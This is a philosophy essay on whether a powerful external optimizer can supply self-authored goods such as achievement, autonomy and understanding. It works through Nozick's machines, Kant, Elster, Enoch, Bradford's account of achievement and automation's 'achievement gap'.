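# Goods that no one else can deliver: achievement, autonomy and understanding under a powerful optimizer

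## Lists of goods, optimizers and Nozick's three machines

In philosophy, well-being means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Some of the things that seem to make a life go well, such as achieving something difficult, running one's own affairs and understanding a hard subject, apparently require the person to supply part of the effort, choosing or thinking. Others, such as love and recognition, seem to require somebody else to give them freely. Suppose that a very capable agent (a machine, a state, a parent, a god) sets out to provide someone with every good there is. It can take over the person's efforts and choices and get better results. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so would destroy some of the goods it meant to provide.

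### What goes on the list

An intrinsic good makes a life better in itself, not only through what it leads to. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker 2015) gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things that are good only as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is good in itself for a person into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, perhaps after correcting those wants for ignorance. Objective list theorists hold that several different things are good for a person, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

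Hooker's list, for example, has five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Achievements count for more when they are more extended and difficult. Knowledge counts for more when it applies widely and explains things, so this good is close to what other writers call understanding. A person has autonomy in her life to the extent that she has a variety of important options, chooses among them by her own value judgements, and has reflected on those judgements at least once.

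To decide whether something belongs on the list, Hooker compares two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of the candidate good. If a life with more achievement seems better for the person, the reason may be that the achievement brought extra pleasure. Hooker responds that people sometimes give up pleasure, friendship and knowledge for the sake of a goal, and that some achieve something without ever finding out. The test relies on a judgement about imagined lives, and a reader who does not share that judgement has little reason to change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends list theories by arguing that hedonism and desire theories also rely on reflective judgement.

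There is no agreed list of goods. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to Hooker, accepts his five goods and argues for two that he rejects. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He does not test autonomy, and he suggests that adding knowledge might be double counting, since the cases where it looks good for someone may be cases of reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. *William Frankena's list of terminal values* is much longer, ranging from life and health to adventure and novelty. James Griffin's list includes understanding, accomplishment and autonomy. Anthony Skelton (2011), in *GRIFFIN, James Patrick (1933- )*, explains that Griffin derived these from what a well-informed person would desire and rejected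 the objective-list theory, though Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, was willing to write of a "list-account". Achievement appears on all of these lists under some name.

### Handing the list to an optimizer

An external optimizer is an agent that acts to make someone else's life score as high as possible by some standard, called the optimizer's objective. The idea predates machine optimizers. Utilitarians hold that morality requires only that people maximize total well-being, so they need a theory of well-being to specify what to maximize.

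Turning a list into an objective takes more than the names of the goods. Each good needs a measure, say g₁ for pleasure and g₂ for friendship, and each measure needs a weight. The simplest way to combine them is a sum:

W = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The optimizer estimates the value of W that would follow from each action it could take, and takes the one with the highest estimate. List theorists have mostly not supplied the weights. Fletcher leaves open whether his goods count equally and whether some of them are necessary for a good life, however much there is of the rest. If some are necessary, a plain sum is the wrong formula. Griffin would let the weights vary between people. According to Skelton, Griffin allows that autonomy might make a particular person so anxious that they would be better off without it.

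If a list theorist leaves out a good, a critic can correct the mistake by argument, but an optimizer working from the same list will give up the missing good whenever doing so produces more of a listed one.

Even if the list is complete and the weights are right, the wording of each entry matters. Frankena's list includes "power and experiences of achievement", and an optimizer that took the phrase literally could satisfy the second half with experiences alone. A similar problem arises when a person hopes to write a novel. If achievement is measured by whether the novel exists, the optimizer does best by writing it, although this would score nothing if the measure were whether the person wrote it.

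Accepting a list of goods does not by itself entitle anyone to act on it. Fletcher notes that others may not be permitted to impose something on you just because it would be good for you. A person can hold very definite views about the good life and still rule out paternalism entirely. But consent does not remove the difficulty with the novel, because someone who begged the optimizer to write it would still not have written it.

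A woman wants to climb a mountain. The route is hard enough that she may fail, but she is fit enough to have a fair chance. A machine could lift her safely to the summit in ten minutes. If it did, it would deliver the result, meaning that it would produce the result itself. It could instead enable her to produce the result, for example by repairing the path, forecasting the weather or teaching her to use an ice axe. Some cases fall in between, such as a machine that lets her climb but tells her where to put each hand and foot. The lift gives her all she wants if she is after the view, but it is not clear that it gives her anything if she wants to have climbed the mountain.

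### The three machines

The best-known discussion of what a machine could and could not do for a person is *The Experience Machine*, a four-paragraph section of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, Nozick imagines three devices in turn. The section reads like a digression in a book about the justification of the state, but Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), thinks it is perhaps the book's most widely discussed passage.

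The experience machine gives its user any experience they want. The user floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brain to make them feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, the user comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years' experiences from a large library. Once back in the tank, they don't know they are in one. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others. Our climber would experience the whole ascent, including the cold fingers, without leaving the laboratory.

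Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in, and offers three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the tank confines us to a reality made up by humans. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states the resulting argument against hedonism as follows: plugging in would not be best for a person; if hedonism were true, it would be; so hedonism is false. He reads Nozick as trusting readers to find the first premise obvious, rather than arguing for it. Some critics suspect that the refusal reflects a bias towards the life one already has, since many people who imagine that they are already on such a machine say they would not unplug.

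Nozick introduces the transformation machine to answer the complaint about character. It turns its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, while keeping them the same individual. Surely, Nozick says, nobody would use it to become as they wished and then go straight into the tank. He concludes that something matters besides experiences and character.

He adds in a footnote that some people would refuse the transformation machine as well, because using it seems like cheating. A single use does not trouble him much. The new person would meet new obstacles, and it is hard to say why this starting point is less earned than the one that genes and upbringing provide. Unlimited use is different, because someone who could push a button and become a person who finds any task easy would have no limits left to strain against. If the climber wakes up one morning with an expert's lungs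 and nerve, for example, she still has to walk to the foot of the rock and climb it, and the machine has only enabled her to do so. If she can press the button again at every hard move, little of the difficulty remains.

Unlike the other two, the result machine changes the world. It produces any result that the user would have produced and adds the user's share to any joint activity. Nozick describes it in one sentence and leaves out the details. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He suggests that perhaps we desire to live, as an active verb, in contact with reality.

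The result machine isolates the question better than the experience machine does. The experience machine takes away several things: true beliefs, real friends, effects on the world, and doing anything. A person might refuse it only because she hates deception. The result machine need not involve deception. The novel is on the shelves, its readers enjoy it, and the user can know where it came from. It is even her novel in a thin sense, since the machine makes only what she would have made. All that is missing is her writing it. If that is a loss, better results will not repair it, and an external optimizer could cause it on a very large scale. An optimizer that could produce a better novel would also have no reason to stop at the one she would have written.

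Nozick's own case for calling it a loss is thin, consisting of a "perhaps" and a report of what he finds disturbing. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he writes that we want to alter reality and create new actuality ourselves, and to choose freely rather than merely seem to. He insists that the connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. But his example is again the experience machine, so he still doesn't separate the value of doing things from the value of not living in an illusion. He gives one more hint in the earlier book, a few pages after the machines, where he conjectures that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them to some overall plan. He then asks, without answering, why one should not simply replace happiness with "meaningfulness" and maximize everybody's total score.

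### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that nobody can hand you an achievement may mean any of the following.

- The good cannot be supplied at all. A woman whom a machine has set down on the summit has not climbed the mountain, and no increase in the machine's power will make it true that she has.
- The good can be supplied but is then worth less. Standing on the summit is worth something however she got there, and worth more if she got there on foot.
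- The good can be supplied, but only with difficulty. A machine could bring it about that she climbs the mountain, by coaching and encouraging her over several years, but this is slow and it may fail.

An optimizer would act differently depending on which of these is true. Suppose that a summit she climbs counts for 10 and a summit the machine carries her to counts for 2. If the machine can take her up twenty mountains in the month she would need to climb one, carrying her scores 40 and letting her climb scores 10, so a maximizer will carry her. If a carried summit counts for nothing, the machine can raise this part of her score only by enabling her to climb. And if the obstacle is merely difficulty, a more capable machine would solve the problem by coaching her better.

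The claims also call for different evidence. Whether someone who was carried up a mountain has climbed it depends partly on what "climb" means. But the definition cannot settle the issue alone, because even if by definition she has not climbed it, she may not have missed anything worth having. How much less reaching the summit is worth when someone is carried there, if it is worth less, is the kind of value judgement that Hooker's paired lives are meant to draw out. How hard it is to help someone without taking over is largely a question of fact about people and helpers.

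Some philosophers hold that no one can give a person achievement, autonomy or understanding, because her own part in these goods is part of what they are. Others conclude that a strong helper must hold back so that the outcome still depends on the person. A more optimistic view treats the problem as one of specification, and holds that a competent optimizer will let the person do things herself if its objective requires it. Others think that people can safely hand their decisions to someone who knows better without losing what matters. Sceptics reply that these goods are overrated, because they are either not intrinsic goods at all or minor ones that plenty of other things could outweigh.

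## The argument that some goods cannot be given

Suppose a woman's list of goods is complete and includes having climbed the mountain. One argument concludes that the list is still a bad objective for an external optimizer, however capable.

1. Some goods on the list are self-authored, meaning that they count as realized only if the person's own effort, choice or thought does part of the work.
2. An optimizer whose objective is the list acts to bring about every good on it.
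3. Whatever the optimizer brings about is not the person's own doing.
4. So the optimizer cannot bring about a self-authored good (from 1 and 3).
5. So even a complete list fails as an objective, because the optimizer must fail at some of the goods on it (from 2 and 4).

A hedonist will reject the argument, since it does not matter to a hedonist who produces a pleasure. Someone who accepts that there are self-authored goods still has to decide how much of the work the person must do. Requiring all of it would be too strict, because every climber relies on people who make boots and maps. If only part is required, the argument has to claim that the optimizer's contribution leaves the person no part at all. But even a machine that tells a climber where to put each hand and foot leaves her the work of pulling herself up.

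The argument also describes the optimizer too simply. An optimizer that maximizes a total does not work through the list item by item. If it predicts that the woman will climb the mountain anyway, its best action may be to leave her alone. So the second premise is true only if "bring about" includes everything the optimizer might do, or choose not to do, while expecting the climb to result.

The third premise is plausible only if "bringing something about" means delivering it, as when a machine sets a climber down on the summit and leaves her nothing to do. If the phrase also covers enabling, the premise is false. A trainer who spends a year getting her fit enough has, in ordinary English, helped to bring it about that she climbs the mountain, but she still climbs it herself.

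The argument therefore equivocates on "bring about". One could repair it by using the phrase to mean "deliver" throughout, but then the second premise becomes a prediction that optimizers will deliver everything. That may be reasonable when delivering is quicker and the list doesn't specify who must do the work, though a list could. The other repair is to show that nobody can bring about another person's self-authored goods by any means. Immanuel Kant seems to have thought this about one such good.

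### Kant on another person's perfection

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the introduction to the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that the two ends everyone has a duty to pursue are their own perfection and other people's happiness. He says I cannot have a duty to pursue my own happiness, because I inevitably want it already, or another person's perfection, because it is a contradiction to require me to do "something which no other but himself can do".

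Kant uses "perfection" to mean the cultivation of a person's abilities, above all the understanding, and of the will, until the person does what duty requires because duty requires it. Perfection in this sense includes only what can result from a person's own deeds, which excludes natural gifts.

Kant's reason depends on the idea that an end is something a person freely chooses to pursue. Other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, as a robber might force me to carry the loot. But the robber can't force me to make the robbery my own end, because adopting an end is a free act and a forced act isn't free. Kant then says that a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own notions of duty. If nobody else can set my ends for me, nobody else can do what my perfection consists in, and so nobody else can have a duty to do it.

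Kant claims that I cannot make another person's perfection my end or have a duty to promote it, but his argument shows only that I cannot achieve it for them. A piano teacher cannot learn for the pupil but can still aim at the pupil's learning. Kant confuses promoting perfection with achieving it, and the numbered argument failed because of the same confusion between enabling a good and delivering it.

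The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick makes a similar complaint in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argues that, by the same reasoning, I could not cultivate virtue in myself either, but only practise it from moment to moment. Yet Kant accepts that people can cultivate virtuous dispositions in themselves. And we plainly cultivate virtue in others, since that is the aim of education and of much of our praise and blame.

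A Kantian could reply that when I cultivate my own virtue, the same person does both the cultivating and the choosing. That is true, but a Kantian who says this accepts that earlier preparation can leave a later choice free. If a year of self-discipline can prepare me to choose freely tomorrow, it is hard to see why a year of somebody else's encouragement could not. Sidgwick does overstate Kant's view, though. He attributes to Kant the view that I can neither help nor hinder my neighbour's free choice, but Kant gives me a duty not to tempt other people into acts for which their consciences may later torment them. That duty makes sense only if one person can make it harder for another to be virtuous.

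Kant allows a good deal of help. He thinks we should promote other people's happiness and let them decide what it includes, although we may refuse them things that we don't think will make them happy and that they have no right to. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, point out that he rules out forcing a gift on anyone except young children and the insane. They read the duty as covering help with people's personal projects as well as their desperate needs, so a neighbour who lends the climber a rope is doing what Kant recommends.

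Some of this help affects a person's character. Baron and Fahmy read Kant as allowing friends to assist with someone's perfection as long as she starts the process and takes charge of it. In *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*, Gregory finds a further duty in Kant to bring the social graces into agreement with morality, so that people come to love virtue. Kant also says that pain and want are great temptations to do wrong, which is why someone might seek a decent income for the sake of their own morality. Relieving somebody else's poverty presumably removes a temptation too.

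Baron and Fahmy add that a good parent uses various tactics to shape a child's character, but that doing the same to an adult, even for her own good, fails to respect her as a rational being. This moral objection does not depend on the argument from contradiction, and it would be unnecessary if shaping an adult's character were impossible.

Kant's reasoning concerns the setting of ends, so it applies most directly to autonomy and less directly to achievements such as climbing a mountain. But he extends it to one kind of happiness. He reports that some writers distinguish satisfaction with one's own conduct from satisfaction with what nature gives one. Kant counts the first under perfection, because only someone who already has that perfection can take satisfaction in their own uprightness. A benefactor can therefore make a person comfortable but cannot supply this kind of contentment. An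 experience machine could presumably produce the same feeling, but the person would have done nothing to be satisfied with.

### Goods that trying drives away

Another reason to think that an optimizer cannot deliver some goods is that the attempt to produce them may rule them out. In *States that are essentially by-products*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1981) describes mental and social states of this kind, which can come about only as by-products of actions that people take for other ends. Fitness can be a by-product of walking to work to save money, but it is not one of these states, because people can also get fit by setting out to.

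One of Elster's examples is spontaneity. A guest who arrives at a party determined to be spontaneous has a plan and keeps checking whether it is working, which a spontaneous person does not do. Another example is sincerity. Elster compares a diarist who hopes posterity will admire their unrivalled sincerity to someone who wants to be well known as an anonymous donor.

Elster's chapter of the same title in *Sour Grapes* (1983) identifies two mistakes about these states. The moral fallacy is to try to bring one about because it is desirable, although the attempt is certain to fail. The intellectual fallacy is to explain someone's being in such a state as the result of a design to produce it. An optimizer with a list would be committing the moral fallacy on a very large scale if all self-authored goods were of this kind, but achievement is not. The climber sets out to climb the mountain, and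 if she succeeds, the fact that she was trying to does not diminish the achievement.

Elster first discusses people who try to produce these states in themselves, then people who try to produce them in others through commands or efforts to impress. Both kinds of attempt defeat themselves. Someone who obeys the order "be spontaneous" is not being spontaneous, and an audience that notices an effort to impress is usually unimpressed.

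Both methods, however, depend on what the other person notices. A host who wants a stiff guest to relax can put on some music and say nothing. Sleep is another of Elster's examples. A person who tries hard to fall asleep tends to stay awake, because the effort and the state it interferes with are in the same mind. A parent who tries hard to get a baby to sleep often succeeds. An external optimizer is likewise separate from the person it helps, so it need not face this obstacle. Elster does try to answer the objection that one could get the desired effect on others by faking unstudied behaviour. But if faking fails only because people see through it, a more skilful helper will fail less often.

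### Enoch on autonomy as a by-product

Enoch applies Elster's idea to autonomy in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023) and in a companion draft about thinking for oneself. He takes an autonomous life to be one that the person's own values and choices shape to a considerable extent, and he tentatively concludes that autonomy is often essentially a by-product. He compares it with excellence. A cellist achieves excellence by playing the cello excellently, not by pursuing excellence as a separate project. Similarly, people are autonomous in how they pursue careers and friendships. Someone who made decisions solely to be autonomous, rather than for the sake of anything she cared about, would be making a fetish of autonomy.

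Enoch allows exceptions. A woman may reasonably turn down the husband her mother recommends, even if she thinks her mother is the better judge, because she wants the choice to be her own. Here she treats autonomy directly as a reason.

He also distinguishes several ways that pursuing something can defeat itself. Sometimes the obstacle is conceptual, as it arguably is with spontaneity. Sometimes it is empirical, as with sleep, since the idea of trying to sleep isn't contradictory but experience shows that trying seldom works. And sometimes it is evaluative, because a person can get what they pursue but pursuing it removes its value. Enoch's example is someone who seeks out heartache because a life without it would be less rich. He thinks the obstacle to pursuing one's own autonomy is partly empirical and partly evaluative.

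Neither obstacle shows that an optimizer cannot bring autonomy about. An optimizer that knows more about people may overcome the empirical obstacle. The evaluative obstacle, as Enoch describes it, arises for a person who pursues her own autonomy, and he accepts that one person's autonomy can give other people reasons to act. Extending this obstacle to an optimizer would require showing that autonomy is worthless if someone else has deliberately fostered it. Children whose parents raised them to think for themselves are a counterexample, unless their independence is worth nothing.

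Enoch does give some reason for caution about aiming at other people's autonomy. His paper is about nudges, which influence people's behaviour by arranging the circumstances in which they choose. For example, a cafeteria owner might put the salads at eye level. Enoch thinks that a person who picks the salad because of where it is falls somewhat short of full autonomy. If the owner put the bacon at eye level instead, anyone who resisted it would deserve all the credit. Enoch concedes that there may be a reason to do this, but other reasons can outweigh it. He says that autonomy is often something to be "sneaked-up on", and that this applies to some extent to other people's autonomy as well as one's own. An optimizer that gave too much weight to autonomy would put the bacon at eye level. This might well make the customers' choices more their own, but most of them would have a worse lunch.

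In another of Enoch's cases, someone tells a customer who keeps kosher that the dish she is reaching for contains bacon, and she puts it back. The remark changes her choice at least as surely as moving the dish would, yet Enoch sees no offence against her autonomy. The information feeds into her reasoning, whereas a nudge such as moving the dish arguably bypasses it. The distinction between enabling and delivering therefore applies to choices as well as to climbs, since someone else can decisively influence what she chooses and still leave the choice to her.

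### Parts and causes

When a climber has climbed a mountain, her boots helped cause that achievement, while the climb is part of it. One way to tell a cause from a part is to replace it with something else that has the same effects. She would still have climbed the mountain in different boots, but not if she had taken a lift to the same summit. For someone who wanted only the view, the climb would have been merely a cause of getting it.

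The argument works only if the person's own activity is part of the good, not just a cause of it. If effort mattered only because it caused pride and strong legs, a capable enough optimizer could produce them another way. Elster's examples include both kinds of case. Not trying is a cause of falling asleep, so a sleeping pill can replace it, but not trying is arguably part of being spontaneous. Kant is clearly talking about parts when he says what a person's perfection consists in. Sidgwick mentions education and praise as causes, so he can be right about what teachers achieve without refuting Kant's claim that no teacher can do the pupil's part.

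But even if only one person can supply part of a good, other people may be able to get her to supply it. For example, only a witness can give her own testimony, but a lawyer can get her to testify by tracking her down, explaining why it matters and driving her to court. The lawyer cannot write her answers or bribe her to give them, because the result would not be the kind of testimony the court needs.

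So some causes spoil the part they produce, and which ones do depends on the good. A woman who climbs a mountain at gunpoint has still climbed it, but she has not acted autonomously. Kant's claim that nobody can be forced to adopt an end rules out supplying autonomy by force, and Enoch's remarks suggest that influences that bypass a person's reasoning don't supply it either.

The third premise of the argument is defensible if it means only that what the optimizer delivers is not the person's own doing. An optimizer can therefore realize self-authored goods only through causes that leave the person's part to her. This removes some of its options, but it does not show that a complete list fails as an objective. In the earlier case, a climbed summit counts for 10 and a carried one for nothing. If training gives the woman a 60 per cent chance of reaching the summit, it has an expected value of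 6, while the lift, which is certain to reach the top, scores zero. Better training might raise her chance to 90 per cent. A high chance of success does not by itself make the climb any less hers, since a fit walker is almost certain to climb a small hill and still does all the walking.

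## Achievement and results supplied by someone else

A fit walker who strolls up a small hill does it herself, but few people would call it an achievement. An achievement must therefore require something more, and the effect of someone else's help depends on what that is. Bradford's *Achievement*, which summarizes her 2015 book of the same name, offers an answer that also provides the strongest case against results supplied by someone else.

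### Effort and knowing what one is doing

Bradford's first condition is that a process leads to a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a musical performance. Many processes meet this condition without being achievements, such as an acorn growing into an oak. The product need not be valuable. Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay achieved something great by climbing Everest, although being on top of a mountain has no value in itself.

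The second condition is difficulty. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most people. Bradford understands difficulty as the effort of the person doing the task. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, explains that Bradford counts only intense effort. If all effort counted, watching television for long enough would be harder than a short, exhausting task.

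The third condition is competence, which means roughly that the person knows what she is doing. Someone who searches a desert with a dowsing rod and happens to find buried treasure has made a great effort, but the discovery is not an achievement, because dowsing is not a way to find treasure. Bradford considers whether competence also requires that success be likely, and decides it does not, because the development of penicillin was an achievement even though it involved a good deal of luck.

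Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something valuable, even though people mostly try to avoid it. Perfectionism is the theory that it is good to develop and exercise characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists nearly always count reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Effort exercises the will and competence exercises reason. According to Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), Bradford thinks exercising both in a single process is worth more than exercising them separately. On this view, lifting weights in the morning and solving crosswords in the afternoon would be worth less than climbing a mountain, which exercises both together.

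In one argument, Bradford compares two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford judges that Jones has achieved more and, since only the difficulty differs, concludes that difficulty adds the value. She also points to hobbies such as baking bread, which people do even when they could easily buy better. This suggests that they think a difficult activity can be worth doing for its own sake.

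If Bradford is right, a machine that sets a woman down on a summit gives her only the part of the achievement that has no value by itself. It leaves out everything that would have made the climb worth doing, and a better machine would not change that. The novel is a less stark case, because a good novel has value whoever wrote it, and Bradford allows a valuable product to add to the worth of an achievement. But if a machine writes the novel, the would-be author still hasn't exercised her will or reason. On Bradford's account, this is a definite fault in Nozick's result machine, which disturbed him for reasons he barely explained.

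The argument combines an account of what achievements are with a theory of why they matter. A reader could accept the account, and so agree that the lift's passenger has achieved nothing, but doubt that this matters.

### From a map to a lift

Most help falls well short of a lift, and different kinds of help weaken different conditions.

A map makes a climb slightly less difficult, because the climber spends less effort finding the way. But it also helps her understand what she is doing, which makes her more competent, and on Bradford's account greater competence makes an achievement more valuable. Reading the map exercises her reason, because she has to match the contour lines to the slope in front of her. So a map may add more to the achievement than it takes away.

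A fixed rope is a rope that an earlier party left anchored to the steep parts of a route so that later climbers can clip on and haul themselves up. It mainly reduces difficulty, because the worst hundred metres take less strength and nerve. Whether the climb is still an achievement depends on how much hard effort the rest of the mountain demands. Forsberg and Skelton (2019) discuss the same issue for biomedical enhancement in *Achievement and Enhancement*. According to Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, they argue that a performance-enhancing drug need not remove all the difficulty of an activity, so what someone does with its help may still be an achievement. The climber might also use the rope to attempt a mountain otherwise beyond her, and work as hard as ever.

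Suppose instead that a guide makes every decision, including the route, the hour of departure, and when she should clip on and rest. She works as hard physically as she would have without him, so most of the difficulty remains. But she shows less competence, because she knows how to walk in crampons but not why they crossed the glacier before dawn, and she would be stuck if the guide fell ill. She has exercised her will fully but her reason only a little. She has still achieved something, though it is closer to keeping up with an expert for fourteen hours than to climbing the mountain herself. She would achieve more with a guide who explained his reasons and let her argue with them, though they might reach the top later.

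The lift removes both difficulty and competence. Pressing a button takes neither effort nor skill, so all that remains is the product.

The damage therefore depends on which part of the task the helper takes over, not only on how much help it gives. A year of lessons is a lot of help, but it may leave the climber with a larger achievement than a single day with the guide would. On Bradford's account, an optimizer should be most reluctant to take over the parts that demand both thought and effort.

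Lessons do raise a problem for Bradford's account, though. If a machine coaches the woman so well that she climbs the mountain without strain, the climb is no longer difficult for her. On Bradford's account it is therefore not an achievement, even though the coaching was meant to make one possible.

### When the expert finds it easy

Bradford herself discusses a case of this kind, in which the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's caprices effortlessly. She accepts that the performance is not an achievement for Heifetz. It counts as an achievement only in a looser sense, because it would be difficult for most talented violinists. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, finds this unsatisfactory because Heifetz was the one who played, so the achievement is either his or nobody's.

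Von Kriegstein also compares himself with the footballer Lionel Messi. Messi's achievements are greater partly because he does more difficult things, yet an amateur may strain just as hard. Messi's years of training cannot fully explain the difference, because some semi-professional has surely trained as hard and remained mediocre. Von Kriegstein's other example is Olympic diving, where dives are not ranked in difficulty by the physical effort they take. He concludes that Bradford has described only one kind of difficulty. The other kind is a low probability of success, which Hirji reports von Kriegstein measures by how likely an adult of average abilities would be to fail.

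Coaching improves the climber's chances, but the average adult would still fail on the same route, so her climb remains difficult in von Kriegstein's second sense. Taking the lift is not difficult in this sense, because nearly anyone can ride in one. Climbing with a fixed rope falls somewhere between the two, because the rope improves everybody's chances.

Von Kriegstein separates internal endowments such as talent, which can make an achievement greater, from external ones such as wealth, which only put more achievements within a person's reach. Hirji doubts that he can keep the two apart. A helper who teaches is a hard case for the distinction, because a climber can buy lessons with money, but the skill she gains from them becomes part of her own ability.

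Hirji adapts an example from Virginia Woolf in which William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with housework and marries her off against her will, and she writes middling sonnets in her spare moments. If Judith struggles more than William, Bradford's view implies that her achievement has more of the value essential to achievements than his. It also implies that her achievement would have had less of this value if someone had relieved her of the housework and she had written much better poems.

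Bradford can reply that William's poems also have value as literature, and that Judith's determination is impressive. She also says that difficulty is not the most important thing in life, so she need not recommend leaving Judith to her chores. But an optimizer that used her measure of achievement would record a loss whenever it made Judith's life easier, and some other good on its list would have to outweigh that loss.

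Hirji avoids this result by distinguishing difficulty that belongs to an activity from difficulty that gets in its way. Revising a line twenty times is part of writing poetry, but doing the laundry first is not. She proposes replacing Bradford's difficulty condition with a requirement that an achievement test the limits of one of the person's capacities. Her tentative list of capacities includes practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and perhaps the will. Testing a capacity often takes effort, but an effortless performance can also show how far someone has developed a skill. If Heifetz had injured his wrist the day before the concert, he would have achieved less, despite his years of practice.

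This gives a helper much more to do. It can hire someone to do Judith's housework, pay for her schooling and find her a quiet room. A good instrument helps a cellist in the same way, since a faulty one would keep her from showing what she can do. But Judith must write the sonnets herself. A machine can buy the climber boots and coach her until she moves easily over rock that once frightened her. She would then need a harder mountain to test her limits, because Hirji defines those limits by what the person can do now.

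Hirji's account is harder to turn into a score. She says Judith achieves a lot as a person of strong will but little as a poet, and offers no single verdict that combines the two. So an optimizer would need a weight for each capacity as well as each good on the list. Hirji also admits that "testing the limits" is vague, though she thinks Bradford's "sufficient effort" is just as vague.

Dunkle keeps the link between achievement and difficulty but measures difficulty by other people's effort. A task is difficult if the average competitor would need more effort to do it than such tasks usually require. Competitors here are people who do or have done similar things, whether or not they take part in an actual contest. Heifetz's performance counts as an achievement because most professional violinists would need a great deal of effort to play as he did. A writer who injects himself with the burning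 ingredient of chilli peppers before starting an essay doesn't make the essay a greater achievement, because other writers don't do this.

But Dunkle drops the competence condition, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with the lift. He thinks the man with the dowsing rod may have a great achievement if the average treasure-hunter would have had to work unusually hard to find the same treasure. By the same reasoning, the lift's passenger may have a great achievement too, because the average climber could reach the same place only with enormous effort. Dunkle can deny that she has achieved anything by treating riding in a lift and climbing as different activities, but he would then have to explain why hunting treasure with a dowsing rod and hunting it with archives are the same activity. He leaves open how to tell activities apart, so his account does not yet settle whether supplied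 results count as achievements.

Dunkle's account also implies that helping some people can affect the achievements of others. He accepts that common practice determines which effort counts, so if nearly everyone took up the chilli injections, the extra effort would start to count. Conversely, once most people who want to reach the summit take the lift, a woman who insists on walking should look rather like the writer with the chilli, whose extra effort doesn't count. Her walk keeps its value only if people still regard climbing on foot as a separate activity with its own competitors, much like a game with its own rules and players. On Bradford's account, the lift makes no difference to the achievement of a woman who ignores it.

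### Automated work

In 2016 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to the computer program AlphaGo. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan asks whether superhuman machines undermine the value of human achievements. On Dunkle's account it seems they do not, because he compares people with other people, and beating the best human players is as hard as it ever was. Bradford would say that Lee's games took just as much effort and skill after AlphaGo as before. Lee lost rank, because he could no longer be the best player of any kind.

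In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) begin with Lee's retirement but are mainly worried about ordinary jobs. They adapt Bradford's account and assess an achievement by four variables: the value of the output, how far the person rather than luck caused it, how much effort, time or stress it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. No single variable is decisive, so someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

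When a machine takes over an entire job, the worker loses whatever achievements the job offered. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. Some supervise, like engineers who design a car for robots to build. Others maintain the robots, and others follow instructions from a machine, like a warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm.

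Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation lowers three of the four variables. Maintenance workers resemble a musician's road crew, who matter to the concert but do not play in it. Workers who follow orders lose the creative part of the work. Supervisors fare best, but even they may have little claim to the result. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them. Machines also reduce the effort a task takes, which is usually why firms buy them, and they weaken the causal link between the worker and the output. Danaher and Nyholm call the resulting loss an achievement gap. They put little weight on the fourth variable, because something done under pressure, like the marathon at gunpoint, can still be an achievement.

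Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that automation may require more effort from workers in other ways. An Uber driver no longer has to search for passengers or plan routes, but may have to drive longer hours for a decent wage and work harder at pleasing customers. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort doesn't always make for a greater achievement, and that effort spent on less valuable tasks still leaves the worker worse off.

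They are less convincing about the value of the output. Someone who keeps a hospital's ventilators running plays a supporting role, yet patients would die without her. The warehouse is a better example, but the main problem there is the one that arose with the mountain guide. The worker who follows the algorithm's route may be exhausted by evening, but she has had almost no chance to use her judgement. Scripter doubts that choosing a path through a warehouse was ever much of an achievement, and thinks the real loss is autonomy. The worker may lose both, since planning her own work is part of doing it competently and part of running her own life.

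Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the mirror image of responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. Scripter reports that Daniel Tigard rejects the comparison because he thinks the two problems have different structures. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people may feel that somebody should answer for it but be unable to find anyone who should. There is no similar puzzle about which worker deserves praise when a robot builds a car unaided, because clearly none of them built it. Tigard still accepts that automation may deprive people of chances to achieve things, so his objection is more about how to describe the problem than how serious it is.

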